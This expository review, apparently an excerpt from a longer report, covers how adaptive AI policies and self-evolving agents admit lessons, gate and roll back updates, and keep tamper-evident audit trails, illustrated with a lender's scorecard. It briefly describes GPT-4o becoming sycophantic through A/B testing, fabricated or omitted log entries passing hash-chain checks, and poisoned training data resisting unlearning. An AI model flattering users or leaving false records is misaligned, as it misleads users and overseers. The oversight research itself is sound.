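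An agent can learn a harmful lesson from an accurate record. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, concludes that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it with more authority or in a wider range of situations. For example, a remark on a web page that a user prefers the fastest option regardless of cost is only a claim. It has more influence if the agent stores it as a preference, and more still if it becomes a rule in a procedure that serves other users.

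The survey therefore separates permission to store information from permission to act on it. Success in one case is evidence that a lesson was useful there, but it isn't permission to turn the lesson into a general rule. Before an agent does that, someone must have authorised the broader use, the lesson must hold in the new setting, and the evidence against it must still be available.

Authority can depend on details that a short note leaves out. In another of Chen and Cheng's simulations, someone tells the agent that a meeting can move to Friday. The message is an approval if the speaker is in charge of the project and advice otherwise. Changing the speaker's authority changed which detail the agent should save in all 64 pairs of cases, while changing only the speaker's job title never did.

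Lessons also become too broad. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives an example from a simulated science laboratory, where an agent remembered that changing the state of a substance may require a lighter, a fire source or an oven. That lesson could help the agent boil water but not freeze it.

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to catch such rules by applying each lesson temporarily and comparing the agent's scores with and without it. By default, they use 8 tasks on which the lesson should help, 16 counterexamples designed to show that it is too broad, and 16 tasks the agent already solves. The agent stores the lesson only if it helps enough, fails at most 5% of the counterexamples and does almost no damage to existing skills. If a useful lesson fails only in certain situations, the method narrows the lesson's conditions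 once and retests it.

In one run, the agent stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. The gate rejected another 101 that had improved the target tasks enough to qualify. Those lessons failed 22.8% of the counterexamples, compared with 1.3% for the stored ones. Without the counterexamples, the share of harmful updates rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. A lesson that passes all sixteen tests could still have a true failure rate as high as 17%, at the 95% confidence level.

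Even a correct lesson may not help on new tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, let agents learn only from failed attempts, without telling them the right answers. On simulated household tasks, reviewers found that GPT-5.6 Sol had misidentified the cause of failure in 31% of its updates. When the researchers kept only lessons that reviewers had verified, agents did better on the original tasks in all five set-ups. But in four of the five, they did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons.

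Successful attempts produced more transferable lessons. A developer could reasonably use them as the main source of examples, but should also keep the failures, because a lesson's success rate can't be calculated without them.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the raw record of each attempt and its outcome but discarding any inferred rule after the current task. Agents can then reconsider the evidence for each task, and a mistaken rule can't become the basis for the next one. Across three benchmarks, this raised the overall success rate on new tasks and reduced the average number of calls to the language model.

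A memory system can also check whether a proposed entry matches its source. In a test, the check in *MemTxn* (2026) accepted all 60 supported values and none of the 179 altered ones. The test drew on only 12 source items, and an entry that repeats a false statement from its source would pass such a check.

### How much feedback a rule needs

Feedback may be sparse or wrong. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that allows or refuses an agent's actions and learns from later feedback on its decisions. The guardrail follows explicit rules, such as one against sending confidential data outside the organisation. A language model proposes new rules, and ordinary software rejects any that are malformed or contradict existing ones. A rule that passes these checks takes effect only once enough records support it.

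If s records support a rule and c contradict it, VEPA represents the rule's unknown error rate by the distribution Beta(1 + c, 1 + s). The rule becomes active when the median of this distribution is at most 5%. With no contradictions, the median is

1 − 0.5^(1/(s + 1)),

so the rule needs 13 supporting records. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32 and two raise it to about 51. Later contradictions can deactivate the rule. Because the test uses the median, a rule that only just passes still has an even chance of an error rate above 5%.

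The experiments compared VEPA with other guardrails that learn from feedback. The F1 scores give equal weight to allow and refuse decisions and have a maximum of 1.

| Feedback | VEPA | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for 5% of events | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Labels for 10% of events | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Labels for 50% of events | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| A tenth of the labels flipped at random | 0.81 | 0.77 |
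| Wrong labels concentrated on one type of attack | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The evidence threshold accounts for only part of this lead. Removing the threshold lowered F1 by 0.03 in a separate test, while removing the software check lowered F1 by 0.13.

The result for randomly flipped labels also doesn't account for lost coverage. If a tenth of labels are wrong, even a perfect rule will appear wrong about a tenth of the time, so with enough feedback it will exceed the 5% limit and lose its authority. That test scored all the guardrails only on events covered by VEPA's active rules, so events that lost coverage would drop out of the score. In a test without flipped labels that counted every event and let a language model decide the uncovered ones, VEPA still came first.

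### What strict rules cost

Requiring ample evidence delays rules for rare events the most. Suppose a VEPA rule applies to one event in 1,000 and the operator gets feedback on 5% of events. Collecting 13 supporting records would take about 260,000 events, and a single wrong label would raise that to about 640,000. A rule against a rare but serious danger could stay inactive for a long time. Nguyen and colleagues allow separate limits for refusing and allowing an action, so an operator can demand less evidence for refusing.

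Strict criteria can also reduce some groups' share of the data. Suppose a lender uses only repayment records that it can confirm through a bank, which it can do for 95% of borrowers in one group but 40% in another. If each group has 1,000 loans, the second group's share of the training data falls from 50% to 30%. Weighting the records by 1/0.95 and 1/0.4 would restore the balance, but this works only if, within each group, people who pay in cash repay as reliably as people who pay through a bank. The lender can at least publish how many records each criterion removes from each group.

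Fixed rules also create incentives. If the lender judges every loan at twelve months, a collections program that offers payment holidays in month eleven could move defaults past the deadline, and the updated scorecard would rate these borrowers as likely to repay. Following a random sample of loans for longer would reveal the delayed defaults.

Excluding records causes most of these problems, so a lender should weight or hold a record where possible, and exclude it only when no later evidence could make it usable.

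The people who write the criteria can also bend them towards the result they want. Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, a design for systems that learn through memory, provide a circularity audit that addresses this risk. Applied to the lender, it would ask:

- Is whoever decides that a borrower has defaulted independent of the scorecard? If not, does the lender describe the label as a proxy?
- Does the lender define success by something outside the system, and check it on a separate sample?
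- Does it report the training score, the change in the model and the final benefit separately?
- Do its results include updates that it stopped or that failed?
- Did it fix its settings and stopping rules before looking at the results?
- Did it check that the update mechanism worked as designed, whether or not the results were good?
- Could the scorecard satisfy the check without predicting repayment any better?

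A companion checklist covers leaks of future information into an update. One of its tests generates a random number after an update and checks whether the number predicts what the update changed. If it does, later data have leaked into the process. Zou and Donz present both checklists as requirements for future experiments and have not tested whether the checklists prevent bad updates.

The question about failed updates applies even to a lender whose records meet all seven criteria. Suppose it tests ten versions of its eligibility rules, each at the 5% significance level, and none makes a real difference. If the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one version will appear to have an effect.

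## When should an updated policy replace the old one?

A lender's new scorecard can be worse than the old one even if the lender trained it only on eligible records. The new scorecard may have fitted chance patterns in the latest loans, or become better for common types of borrower but worse for rare ones. Eligibility criteria only control which records go into an update, so the lender also needs an update gate that tests the new scorecard before it replaces the old one.

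Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, describe a gate for robots that learn one task after another. Its steps suit other policies too:

1. Choose one candidate, using any development data.
2. Freeze the candidate, and fix the comparisons, the number of test cases and the permitted risk of error.
3. Draw fresh cases that had no part in training or choosing the candidate, and run the old and new policies on them.
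4. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference in success on each task.
5. Accept the candidate if every interval lies above the required minimum, reject it if any interval lies wholly below, and otherwise defer the decision.
6. Retire the test cases, whatever the decision.

In the experiments, a candidate policy had to raise the success rate on the new task by at least 5 percentage points, and lose no more than 5 points on any old task, to replace the old one. The guarantee covers only the tasks tested, and only while conditions stay the same.

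A lender can take its fresh cases from the loans it approved at random and reserved for testing. It can score both scorecards on the same loans because it knows how each loan turned out. It can't compare two policies that set different interest rates this way, because each borrower gets only one rate and the rate may affect repayment. To compare those policies, the lender needs to randomly assign borrowers to each one.

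### Why the same cases should test both policies

Suppose the old scorecard is right about 80% of loans. The new one corrects 3% of all cases and spoils 1%, so it is right about 82%. If the lender tests each scorecard on a separate sample of 1,000 loans, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.8 · 0.2 + 0.82 · 0.18)/1,000) = 0.018.

The gain of 0.02 is barely larger than that, so it could easily be chance. If both scorecards judge the same 1,000 loans, only the cases on which they disagree add noise, and the standard error is

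√((0.03 + 0.01 − 0.02²)/1,000) = 0.006.

The gain is now more than three standard errors. Separate samples would need about 7,800 loans each to be as precise.

A gate gets this benefit only if its confidence bound accounts for how rarely the policies disagree. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, uses only the range of possible results. Ma and Wu calculate that a gate using this bound needs 4,229 pairs of attempts per comparison to rule out a loss of 5 points, even when the candidate behaves exactly like the old policy on an old task. Their calculation assumes three comparisons and a total error risk of 5%.

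Counting disagreements requires far fewer pairs. If the candidate spoiled 5% of cases, the chance of seeing no spoiled case in n pairs would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 59 pairs. Ma and Wu's gate divides its error risk among several bounds, so it requires this chance to be about 0.25%, which takes 117 pairs.

The gates were tested on a simulated robot that learned to push objects to a target. Across 32 runs of eight updates each, at least one candidate met the requirements in 233 of the 256 updates. The check budget is the number of attempts, by either policy, that a gate could use per update.

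| Check budget | Updates admitted by counting disagreements | Updates admitted with a bound based on observed variance | Updates admitted with Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 229 | 195 | 0 |

No admitted update broke the requirements, but the Hoeffding gate made no errors only because it admitted no updates. A gate's error rate is therefore of little use without the number of good updates it blocked.

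### Why a test set wears out

Suppose a lender tests 100 scorecards on the same 100 loans, and each would be right about 70% of future loans. If their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 81% by luck. A 95% confidence bound assumes that the lender chose the scorecard without looking at these results, so it doesn't hold for the winner. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a paired gate for agents' skills, calls this the Optimizer's Curse. When each candidate builds on earlier winners, the policy can gradually fit the test cases without training on them.

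*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the usual rule for accepting changes on small language models that solved school mathematics problems. Another model proposed changes to their instructions, and the rule kept any change that raised the score on the same 40 problems. In runs with one large improvement to find, 30–42% of the kept changes brought no gain on 120 fresh problems. In runs with no real improvement to find and some randomness in the answers, the rule still kept 13–21 changes per run.

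ZayxShawn's alternative treats the test as a bet. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and counts only problems that exactly one version solves. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 when the new version wins and by 0.5 when the old version wins, and it accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the tester checks the running result, so the gate can accept the change as soon as the stake reaches 20. That takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss.

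In the runs with one large improvement, this gate kept only that improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule. When the available improvement was smaller, strong evidence was harder to obtain, so the gate gained 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the usual rule.

The 1-in-20 limit applies to each candidate. A hundred useless candidates could still produce five false acceptances on average, and the proof doesn't cover the way reused problems shape later candidates. Ma and Wu limit the risk over the whole sequence by drawing fresh cases and giving attempt t an error allowance of

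6δ/(π²t²),

where δ is the total. If δ is 5%, the allowance is 3% for the first attempt, 0.8% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth, and the sum never exceeds 5%. Later updates therefore need more evidence, which is a growing burden for a policy that changes every few hours.

### How small losses add up

A policy can also get worse even when every update passes a valid test. If the test allows a loss of 1 point per update, ten updates can lower performance by 10 points. Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A series of drugs, each "not much worse" than the last, can end with one that hardly works. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies bio-creep in medical software whose makers could release changes under a procedure approved in advance.

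Always comparing candidates with the original version prevents a decline below that version but doesn't protect later gains. In Ma and Wu's example, a robot's success on a task rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%, still within 5 points of where it started. Their gate therefore adopts a new reference version for a task whenever the test shows it is at least as good as the old reference. The rule in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) instead requires progress, by limiting the chance of adopting a candidate whose true gain is below a positive minimum.

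In simulations by Feng and colleagues, simple approval rules regularly led to bio-creep, whether they compared candidates with the original or the current version. Rules that limited errors over the whole sequence of updates kept bio-creep under control and still approved most beneficial changes. The simulations assumed that patients and data sources stayed the same. Models often need updating because patients or data sources have changed, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such error limits can fail in that case.

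### What a gate can block and what it can miss

Ma and Wu also let the gates' decisions affect later training, with a check budget of 2,000. Replay here means training the robot on examples of old tasks along with the new one.

| Method | Updates adopted | Final success | Success lost on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Adopt every update trained on the new task only | 100% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
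| Adopt every update trained with replay | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Gate that counts disagreements | 37.1% | 59.6% | 0 points |

The gate prevented the forgetting that ruined the performance of the robot trained only on new tasks. But replay also prevented it without a gate, and the gated robot missed 60% of its opportunities for an acceptable update. The simulated tasks were easy to learn separately, so replay might do less well on a real robot. Still, improving how a policy learns can help more than testing its updates.

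In *STRAL*, Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues (2026) studied a gate that needs fewer resources, using recorded security alerts. Monitoring software can raise far more alerts than analysts can read, so a model selects which ones to show them. STRAL monitors the model's scores for changes, obtains the true labels of selected alerts and uses them to extend the model. An optional gate accepts a new version only if it catches at least as many important alerts as the old one and raises no more false alarms on previously labelled alerts.

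On Wazuh, one of the sets of alerts, the guard accepted seven candidates and rejected eight. False alarms fell from 522 to 471 with the guard but rose to 546 without it. Yet the guarded model missed two attack-related alerts that the original model had caught, while the unguarded model missed six. The guard's test set contained training examples and alerts that STRAL had selected for labelling, and the guard didn't account for chance, so passing it couldn't guarantee good results on later alerts.

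On a second set, NAD-CD, the guard rejected all 71 candidates, so the original model stayed in place. The guarded system used 3,550 labels and the unguarded one used 2,000, partly because the unguarded system stopped requesting labels when its model reached its size limit. It isn't clear whether rejecting every candidate was the right choice. Unguarded updates raised the share of important alerts caught from 36% to 40%, but they also raised false alarms from 1,400 to 3,517. The updated model gained 3,000 detections but lost 2,328 of those the original had made, or 40%, and an operator couldn't see that loss from the net gain of 672 alone.

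### When always deploying did no harm

*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) examines when a gate helps a system that detects network attacks. It measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: attacks classified correctly and normal traffic classified correctly. In one experiment, the traffic did not change, and the old model had learned from 2,000 examples of each class, while its replacements had learned from 512. Deploying every replacement lowered balanced accuracy by 1.7, 0.65 and 0.24 points on three datasets. A gate with only 32 labelled test cases reduced these losses to 0.2 points or less.

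When the candidate replacements were also trained on 2,000 examples of each class, the average loss disappeared and the gate had no detectable benefit. The gate had mainly been compensating for poorly trained candidates. But this training required 2,976 more labels per candidate, so the gate might be cheaper where labels are expensive.

The researchers then replayed real traffic in time order. Deploying every update did at least as well as never adapting in all thirteen replays, four of which are in the table. The simple gate required an update to score better on a small labelled sample, and the strictest gate limited the risk of a false acceptance over the whole deployment.

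| Replay | Accuracy without adapting | Gain from always deploying | Gain with the simple gate | Gain with the strictest gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Wednesday, tested on Friday | 51.8% | 35.3 points | 28.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Trained on Thursday, tested on Friday | 49.0% | 36.1 points | 26.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Trained and tested within Wednesday | 84.7% | 6.5 points | 5.8 points | 0.6 points |
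| Trained on the first 20% of another dataset | 82.9% | 8.4 points | 11.1 points | 10.8 points |

In the first two replays, new kinds of attack had made the old model little better than guessing, so almost any replacement helped and each rejection hurt performance. In the last replay, the old model still worked fairly well, and both gates scored higher than always deploying. A gate is therefore most useful when the old policy is sound and the candidate is doubtful, but a strict gate can do more harm than the updates it blocks if the old policy has failed.

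Thirteen replays can't show how often bad updates occur in practice. They also used the datasets' own labels, so the result may not hold for a lender or a police force, which observes outcomes selectively.

An operator can decide how strict to be about replacing the old policy based on how well it has performed recently. In another experiment, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that the more the old model had recently declined, the more a replacement helped (a correlation of about −0.7 between its recent accuracy and the benefit). The strength of the alarm that triggered retraining barely predicted the benefit.

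They also derive the smallest gain that justifies a switch:

cost of deployment / (cost of one error × number of future decisions).

If switching scorecards costs $5,000, an error costs $50, and the lender expects 10,000 decisions before the next update, the new scorecard should reduce the error rate by at least 1 percentage point. Money already spent on training the new scorecard doesn't count, because rejecting the scorecard won't recover it.

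### Human approval

Meta uses both an automatic test and a human decision to update Diviner, its system of agents that look for the causes of infrastructure failures. The agents follow written diagnostic procedures, called skills, which Meta can update without retraining a model (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, *Diviner*, 2026). When reviews of past incidents reveal a recurring gap, the system proposes a change. It then replays saved incidents with the old and new versions, giving both only the information available at the time of each incident. If the new version fixes the target cases without significant damage elsewhere, the skill's owner examines the change, the evidence and any regressions, then decides whether to approve the change.

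In more than 100 cycles, the system proposed about 30 new skills. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that passed the earlier checks. That could mean the replay had already removed the bad proposals, or that owners rarely challenge a proposal that has passed. Recording why owners rejected the other 10%, and sometimes including a proposal with a known fault, would help distinguish the two.

The measured quality of updated skills rose by 20–40%, but the mix of incidents may also have changed. Ghosh and colleagues say the results do not establish that the updates improve future investigations. To find out, they would need to compare the old and new versions on later incidents that were not used to write or test the changes.

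*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) goes further and rules out automatic changes in response to incidents. KYA is open-source software that scores the risk of AI agents and restricts what they may do. After a serious incident, it can propose new weights for its risk score, but an operator must approve them before they take effect. The rule in the code's documentation is "Never auto-tune", because a single false alarm could otherwise silently weaken the system's controls. KYA also prevents customers from setting a weight below the platform's default, which limits the damage from an operator's mistake. Quadri presents human approval as a safety principle and doesn't test it against an automatic gate.

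Automatic tests and human review catch different faults. A paired test can detect that a revised scorecard will misjudge 2% more borrowers, which a person can't see by reading it. But a test measures only what its designers chose to measure, as OpenAI learned when its A/B tests favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o. A reviewer can ask whether the measure still makes sense, or notice that a proposal would widen an agent's permissions. Review also takes time, and there is little of it when a model changes every five hours. An operator could accept routine updates if they pass the automatic test, and require human approval only for changes to the reward, the permissions or the gate itself.

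### Staged release and the comparison group

In a staged release, the new policy first runs in shadow mode, making predictions while the old policy still decides. It then handles a small share of real cases, and the operator increases the share if the results are acceptable. Each stage tests a limited number of cases, so it can miss rare errors. If 300 decisions produce no serious error, the operator can rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but a policy with a 0.5% error rate would pass more than a fifth of such trials without a serious error. A lender also has to wait months to see whether borrowers repay, so its early stages can reveal a software fault or a sudden change in approvals but not a rise in defaults.

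The usual way to judge an updated policy is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version. Feedback loops can spoil this comparison if both versions keep learning from a shared pool of data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) gives the example of a video site testing a new ranking method that shows more long videos. The pool then contains more data on long videos than the old method would have produced, which changes the recommendations in both groups. In simulations for *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023), methods that explored little looked excellent with pooled data, which gave a false picture of how they would perform alone. They had probably benefited from the other methods' exploration.

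The site can avoid this by training each version only on data from its own users. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) warns that both models then have less data and may perform worse. If the new version serves 5% of users, it also has far less data than the old one and may lose the comparison for that reason alone.

The operator of a policy that updates repeatedly also needs to keep an unadapted version handling a group of cases. Comparing each update only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. In the study by Ndichu and colleagues, comparison with the original model revealed detections that later versions had lost. The unadapted version doesn't learn from the other cases, and the adaptive policy shouldn't train on this group's data either, because it wouldn't have that data if it handled every case. Members of the group may get worse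 decisions as the old version becomes outdated, so a lender could keep the group small and replace the unadapted version at fixed intervals, while still testing new scorecards against older ones on stored cases.

The operator should set rollback triggers before release, when nobody yet has a result to defend. Each trigger needs a measure, a limit, a minimum number of cases and a person or program with the authority to act. The measure has to suit the policy. For example, van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a clinical model can lower its own AUC by preventing deaths, so a trigger based on AUC could remove a model that saves lives.

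Checking a trigger every day raises the chance of a false alarm, for the same reason that reusing a test set does. ZayxShawn's betting test can solve this if the old version keeps running in shadow mode and the operator can score both versions on the same cases. The stake now grows whenever only the old version is right, and the rollback happens when it reaches 20.

Rollback is quick only if the operator has kept the old version working. Diviner keeps earlier versions of each skill and can disable a new version after release. But the old version may no longer suit current conditions. In the replay where the original intrusion detector's accuracy had fallen to 51.8%, restoring it would have undone a 35-point gain, so an operator may also need a more recent version to return to.

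## What should an audit trail let an investigator establish and undo?

Suppose a lender learns about repayments through a data feed from its bank. From 3 to 5 March 2026, a software fault makes the feed report repaid loans as defaults, which leaves 2,000 false defaults in the lender's records. The lender refits its scorecard on the evening of 4 March, when 1,300 of them have arrived, and deploys it as version 42 the next morning. It fits version 43 on 11 March and deploys it the next day. An employee notices the fault on the morning of 20 March. By then, at 1,000 applications a day, the lender has used the two versions to decide 15,000 applications.

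The bank had repaired the feed six days before the lender fitted version 43, but all 2,000 false defaults were still in the training data. If the lender trained on 50,000 loans and 5% of them really defaulted, the false records raised the apparent default rate to 9%.

### Tracing the damage

An investigator can start at the feed and work forwards. Each step requires something from the audit trail.

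| What the investigator must find | What the trail must contain |
|---|---|
| The mislabelled records | the source and arrival time of every outcome |
| The updates that used them | the exact set of records behind each training run |
| The versions that resulted | the version each run produced, and the version it started from |
| The decisions those versions made | the version behind every decision |
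| Who approved each version | the person, the time, the test results and any exceptions |
| The last clean version | an ordered history of versions, with a working copy of each |

The arrival time matters because a borrower may have paid on 28 February but the feed reported it on 3 March, so a search by payment date would miss that record. The starting version matters if the lender adjusts the previous scorecard instead of fitting a new one, because version 44 could then inherit errors from version 43 even if its own data were clean.

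The investigator should also check where the test results came from. If the loans in the update gate's test set came through the same feed, whoever approved version 42 also relied on false outcomes. The lender can restore version 41, the last clean version, only if it also kept the cut-off and the code that calculated the applicants' features.

Most of the 15,000 applicants would probably have received the same decision without the fault. To find the others, the investigator can refit versions 42 and 43 on the same records with the correct labels, then compare the refitted versions' decisions on the stored applications with the original ones. Running version 41 on those applications would be a worse test, because some of its decisions would differ from version 43's only because version 43 was trained on a week or two of newer loans. If refitting turns 600 refusals into approvals, the lender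 knows whom the fault harmed. This is possible only if the lender kept the applications, the training code and any random seeds.

### A trail for the whole life cycle

Many organisations have some of this information scattered across training logs, configuration files and emails. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single ordered record that runs from data collection to monitoring after release. Each entry gives an event's time, actor and type, and identifies the model, dataset and deployment it concerns.

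Software records technical events, such as registering a dataset, finishing a training run, changing a live configuration or opening an incident. People record approvals, waivers of normal controls, and attestations (statements that, for example, an evaluation is complete), along with the reasons for each decision and its scope.

The shared identifiers connect these events. In the lender's case, a search for the dataset of 4 March would return the training run that used it. The investigator could then follow that run to version 42, its test results, the approval and the deployment. When a developer trains a model on people's feedback, the trail should also record how the developer collected the feedback, which preference dataset or reward model came from it, and which training runs used that dataset or reward model. An organisation can add rules for particular uses, such as requiring approval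 before every deployment.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to show that developers can add such a trail with few changes to their code. The library registers datasets by version, source and number of rows, so it would identify the dataset of 4 March but not the 1,300 false rows in it. To identify those rows, the lender needs provenance fields on each outcome. They illustrate the trail with invented incidents at a bank and a health system, and leave studies with real auditors to future research. They also acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes, which is why the investigator above had to refit the scorecards.

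### When the record can't settle the question

The investigator will also want to know whether the lender followed its own eligibility criteria. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this policy checkability. A record can show compliance with a rule, show a violation, or leave the question undecidable.

For example, if a lender may train its scorecard only on loans it granted at least twelve months earlier, the training run of 4 March 2026 may use only loans granted on or before 4 March 2025.

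| Record used in the run | Result |
|---|---|
| Loan granted on 10 February 2025 | complies |
| Loan granted on 15 September 2025 | violates the rule |
| Loan with no grant date | undecidable |

Nian and colleagues proved that a rule is undecidable if a field it requires is missing from every relevant record, no matter how many events the system logged. For example, a lender that never stores grant dates can't show that any of its loans complied with a rule that depends on them. The result covers rules that software can check from recorded fields, so a requirement to train on "representative" loans would first need a precise definition of "representative".

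An auditor usually has to judge a claim about many actions, such as "every loan used in March met the twelve-month rule". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shows that such a claim is easier to refute than to support. One authenticated violation refutes it, while supporting it requires every known loan to comply and evidence that the list of loans is complete. If the lender lost part of the log, the claim may be undecidable, and the auditor should report the loss as a separate failure instead of treating it as proof of a violation. Zhao recommends fixing the rule version, the period, the required records and the method of judging them before anyone looks at the evidence.

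### Recording why the system chose an action

An investigator may also need to explain a single decision. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a "decision artifact", a stored record of the request, the options considered, the reasons for rejecting some of them, and the final choice. In September 2026, Chernov compared it with an admission log, which comes from a system that accepts or rejects proposals one at a time. The test used ten decisions based on published rules for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many computers.

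| Question an auditor might ask | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | yes | yes |
| Which option did it use? | yes | no |
| What else did it consider? | yes | no |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | yes | yes |
| Was an acceptable alternative available? | yes | no |
| Can an auditor derive the decision again from the record? | yes | no |

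An investigator could therefore answer all six questions from the artifact and two from the log. But Chernov built the system and chose the questions, and two of the four questions that were unanswerable from the log concern alternatives, which an admission system never receives. The comparison is useful as a list of what to record, but it doesn't measure how much the artifact would improve investigations.

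Answering the last question also establishes only that a choice followed from the recorded rankings and test results, not that those were correct. Chernov could derive all ten choices again by taking the highest-ranked option that had passed the rules. None of the six questions covers the data the policy had learned from. To investigate the faulty feed, the lender would need each artifact to record a policy version that can be traced to its training run.

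### What a hash chain can and can't prove

An investigator has to know whether someone changed the trail after the incident. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each entry carries a hash that also depends on the entry before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the i-th entry in a fixed format, hᵢ is its hash, SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain works as follows:

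1. The system writes a new entry and joins it to the previous entry's hash.
2. It computes the hash of the two together and stores it with the new entry.
3. An auditor later recomputes every hash from the beginning and compares the results with the stored ones.

If someone edits entry 500 to change the name of the person who approved version 42, the entry's stored hash no longer matches its contents. If the forger replaces that hash too, entry 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. *AuditWeave* (2026) points out that someone who controls the storage could still recompute all the later hashes. The lender can guard against this by regularly giving the latest hash to an outside party. It has to start doing so before anything goes wrong, because a hash shared on 20 March can't show that nobody altered the log on 19 March.

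A valid hash chain doesn't show that its entries are true. Each of the 2,000 false defaults would get a valid hash. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent's model and writes the record. They made the harness omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and insert a fabricated sentence in another 14, and the hash chain verified in all 28.

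A chain also cannot show that the log is complete, because an entry that was never written leaves no broken link. Dai and colleagues found that in 19 of 28 runs with one model, the unmodified SWE-agent harness saved a record that lacked tool calls the model had made. Entries can also disappear from the end. In Shaw's experiment, a database confirmed entries before saving them to disk, and crashes over five runs destroyed the entries for seven decisions that users had already received. Every shortened chain still verified. Replaying a chain can confirm that the newest entries are intact only if someone else knows where the chain should end, although Ojewale and colleagues state that replay confirms that nobody has truncated the trail.

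Saving each decision before announcing it prevents this kind of loss. Shaw tested a system that does this and withholds any decision it can't save. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of faults and about 156,000 requests, every decision a user received was in the log. The log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the user, so an investigator can't assume the user acted on every recorded decision.

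To find false or missing entries, the investigator needs a record from a second, independent source. Zhao proved that signatures and hash chains over an organisation's own entries can't show that the log is complete, because leaving out an action changes none of the other entries. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the records with this ledger exposed 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. In an earlier test, people who read the records without the ledger identified 37% of the altered ones by majority vote. The lender could compare its log with its bank statements every day, which would have revealed the faulty feed on 3 March.

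### Rollback and retraining

Rollback is the fastest repair. The lender puts version 41 back into use with its old cut-off and feature code, so the contaminated versions stop making decisions. But the false defaults are still in the training data, so version 44 will learn from them again unless the lender first pauses updates and corrects or quarantines those records. Rollback also discards whatever versions 42 and 43 learned from correct outcomes.

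Retraining from scratch without the bad records removes their direct influence completely. Its main drawback, according to *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026), is that the operator has to store the full dataset. In this incident, correcting the records is better than deleting them, and the lender can do so because the bank knows who paid. Deleting 2,000 repaid loans would raise the apparent default rate from 5% to 5.2%. The overall error is small, but if all 2,000 loans belonged to customers of one bank, the lender would lose much of its evidence that those customers repay.

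Retraining also works only if the investigator has found all the bad records. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that when unknown bad records remain in the data, a retrained model isn't a reliable standard for judging whether a repair succeeded.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model directly to try to remove the influence of particular records. It is attractive for a large model that takes weeks to train, but makes little sense for a scorecard that a lender can refit in minutes.

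The evidence on its reliability is mixed. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) reports removing the effect of 50 contaminated points in a small artificial dataset. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on an image classifier trained with flipped labels, a case that closely resembles the faulty feed. Results varied by method, and one that preserved the model's accuracy with 2,500 flipped labels failed to do so with 5,000.

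Deliberately planted data are harder to remove. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) describes experiments in which Pawelczyk and colleagues gave unlearning methods only poisoned records to remove. The methods often failed to eliminate the behaviour those records had caused, across several types of attack and model. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, existing methods also degrade rapidly when the operator has identified less than 80% of the bad records, which in the lender's case would be fewer than 1,600 of the 2,000.

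It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared unlearned models with models retrained without the data. Even when an unlearned model's outputs suggested that it had forgotten the data, it often still differed internally from the retrained models. An incomplete repair could therefore pass a test that checks only outputs.

Adaptive policies pose a further problem because they learn in stages. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that when an unlearning method uses only the records to be forgotten, its result depends on the order in which the model learned from its data. A method that ignores this order can't always reproduce the result of retraining, so the trail should record the order of updates as well as their contents.

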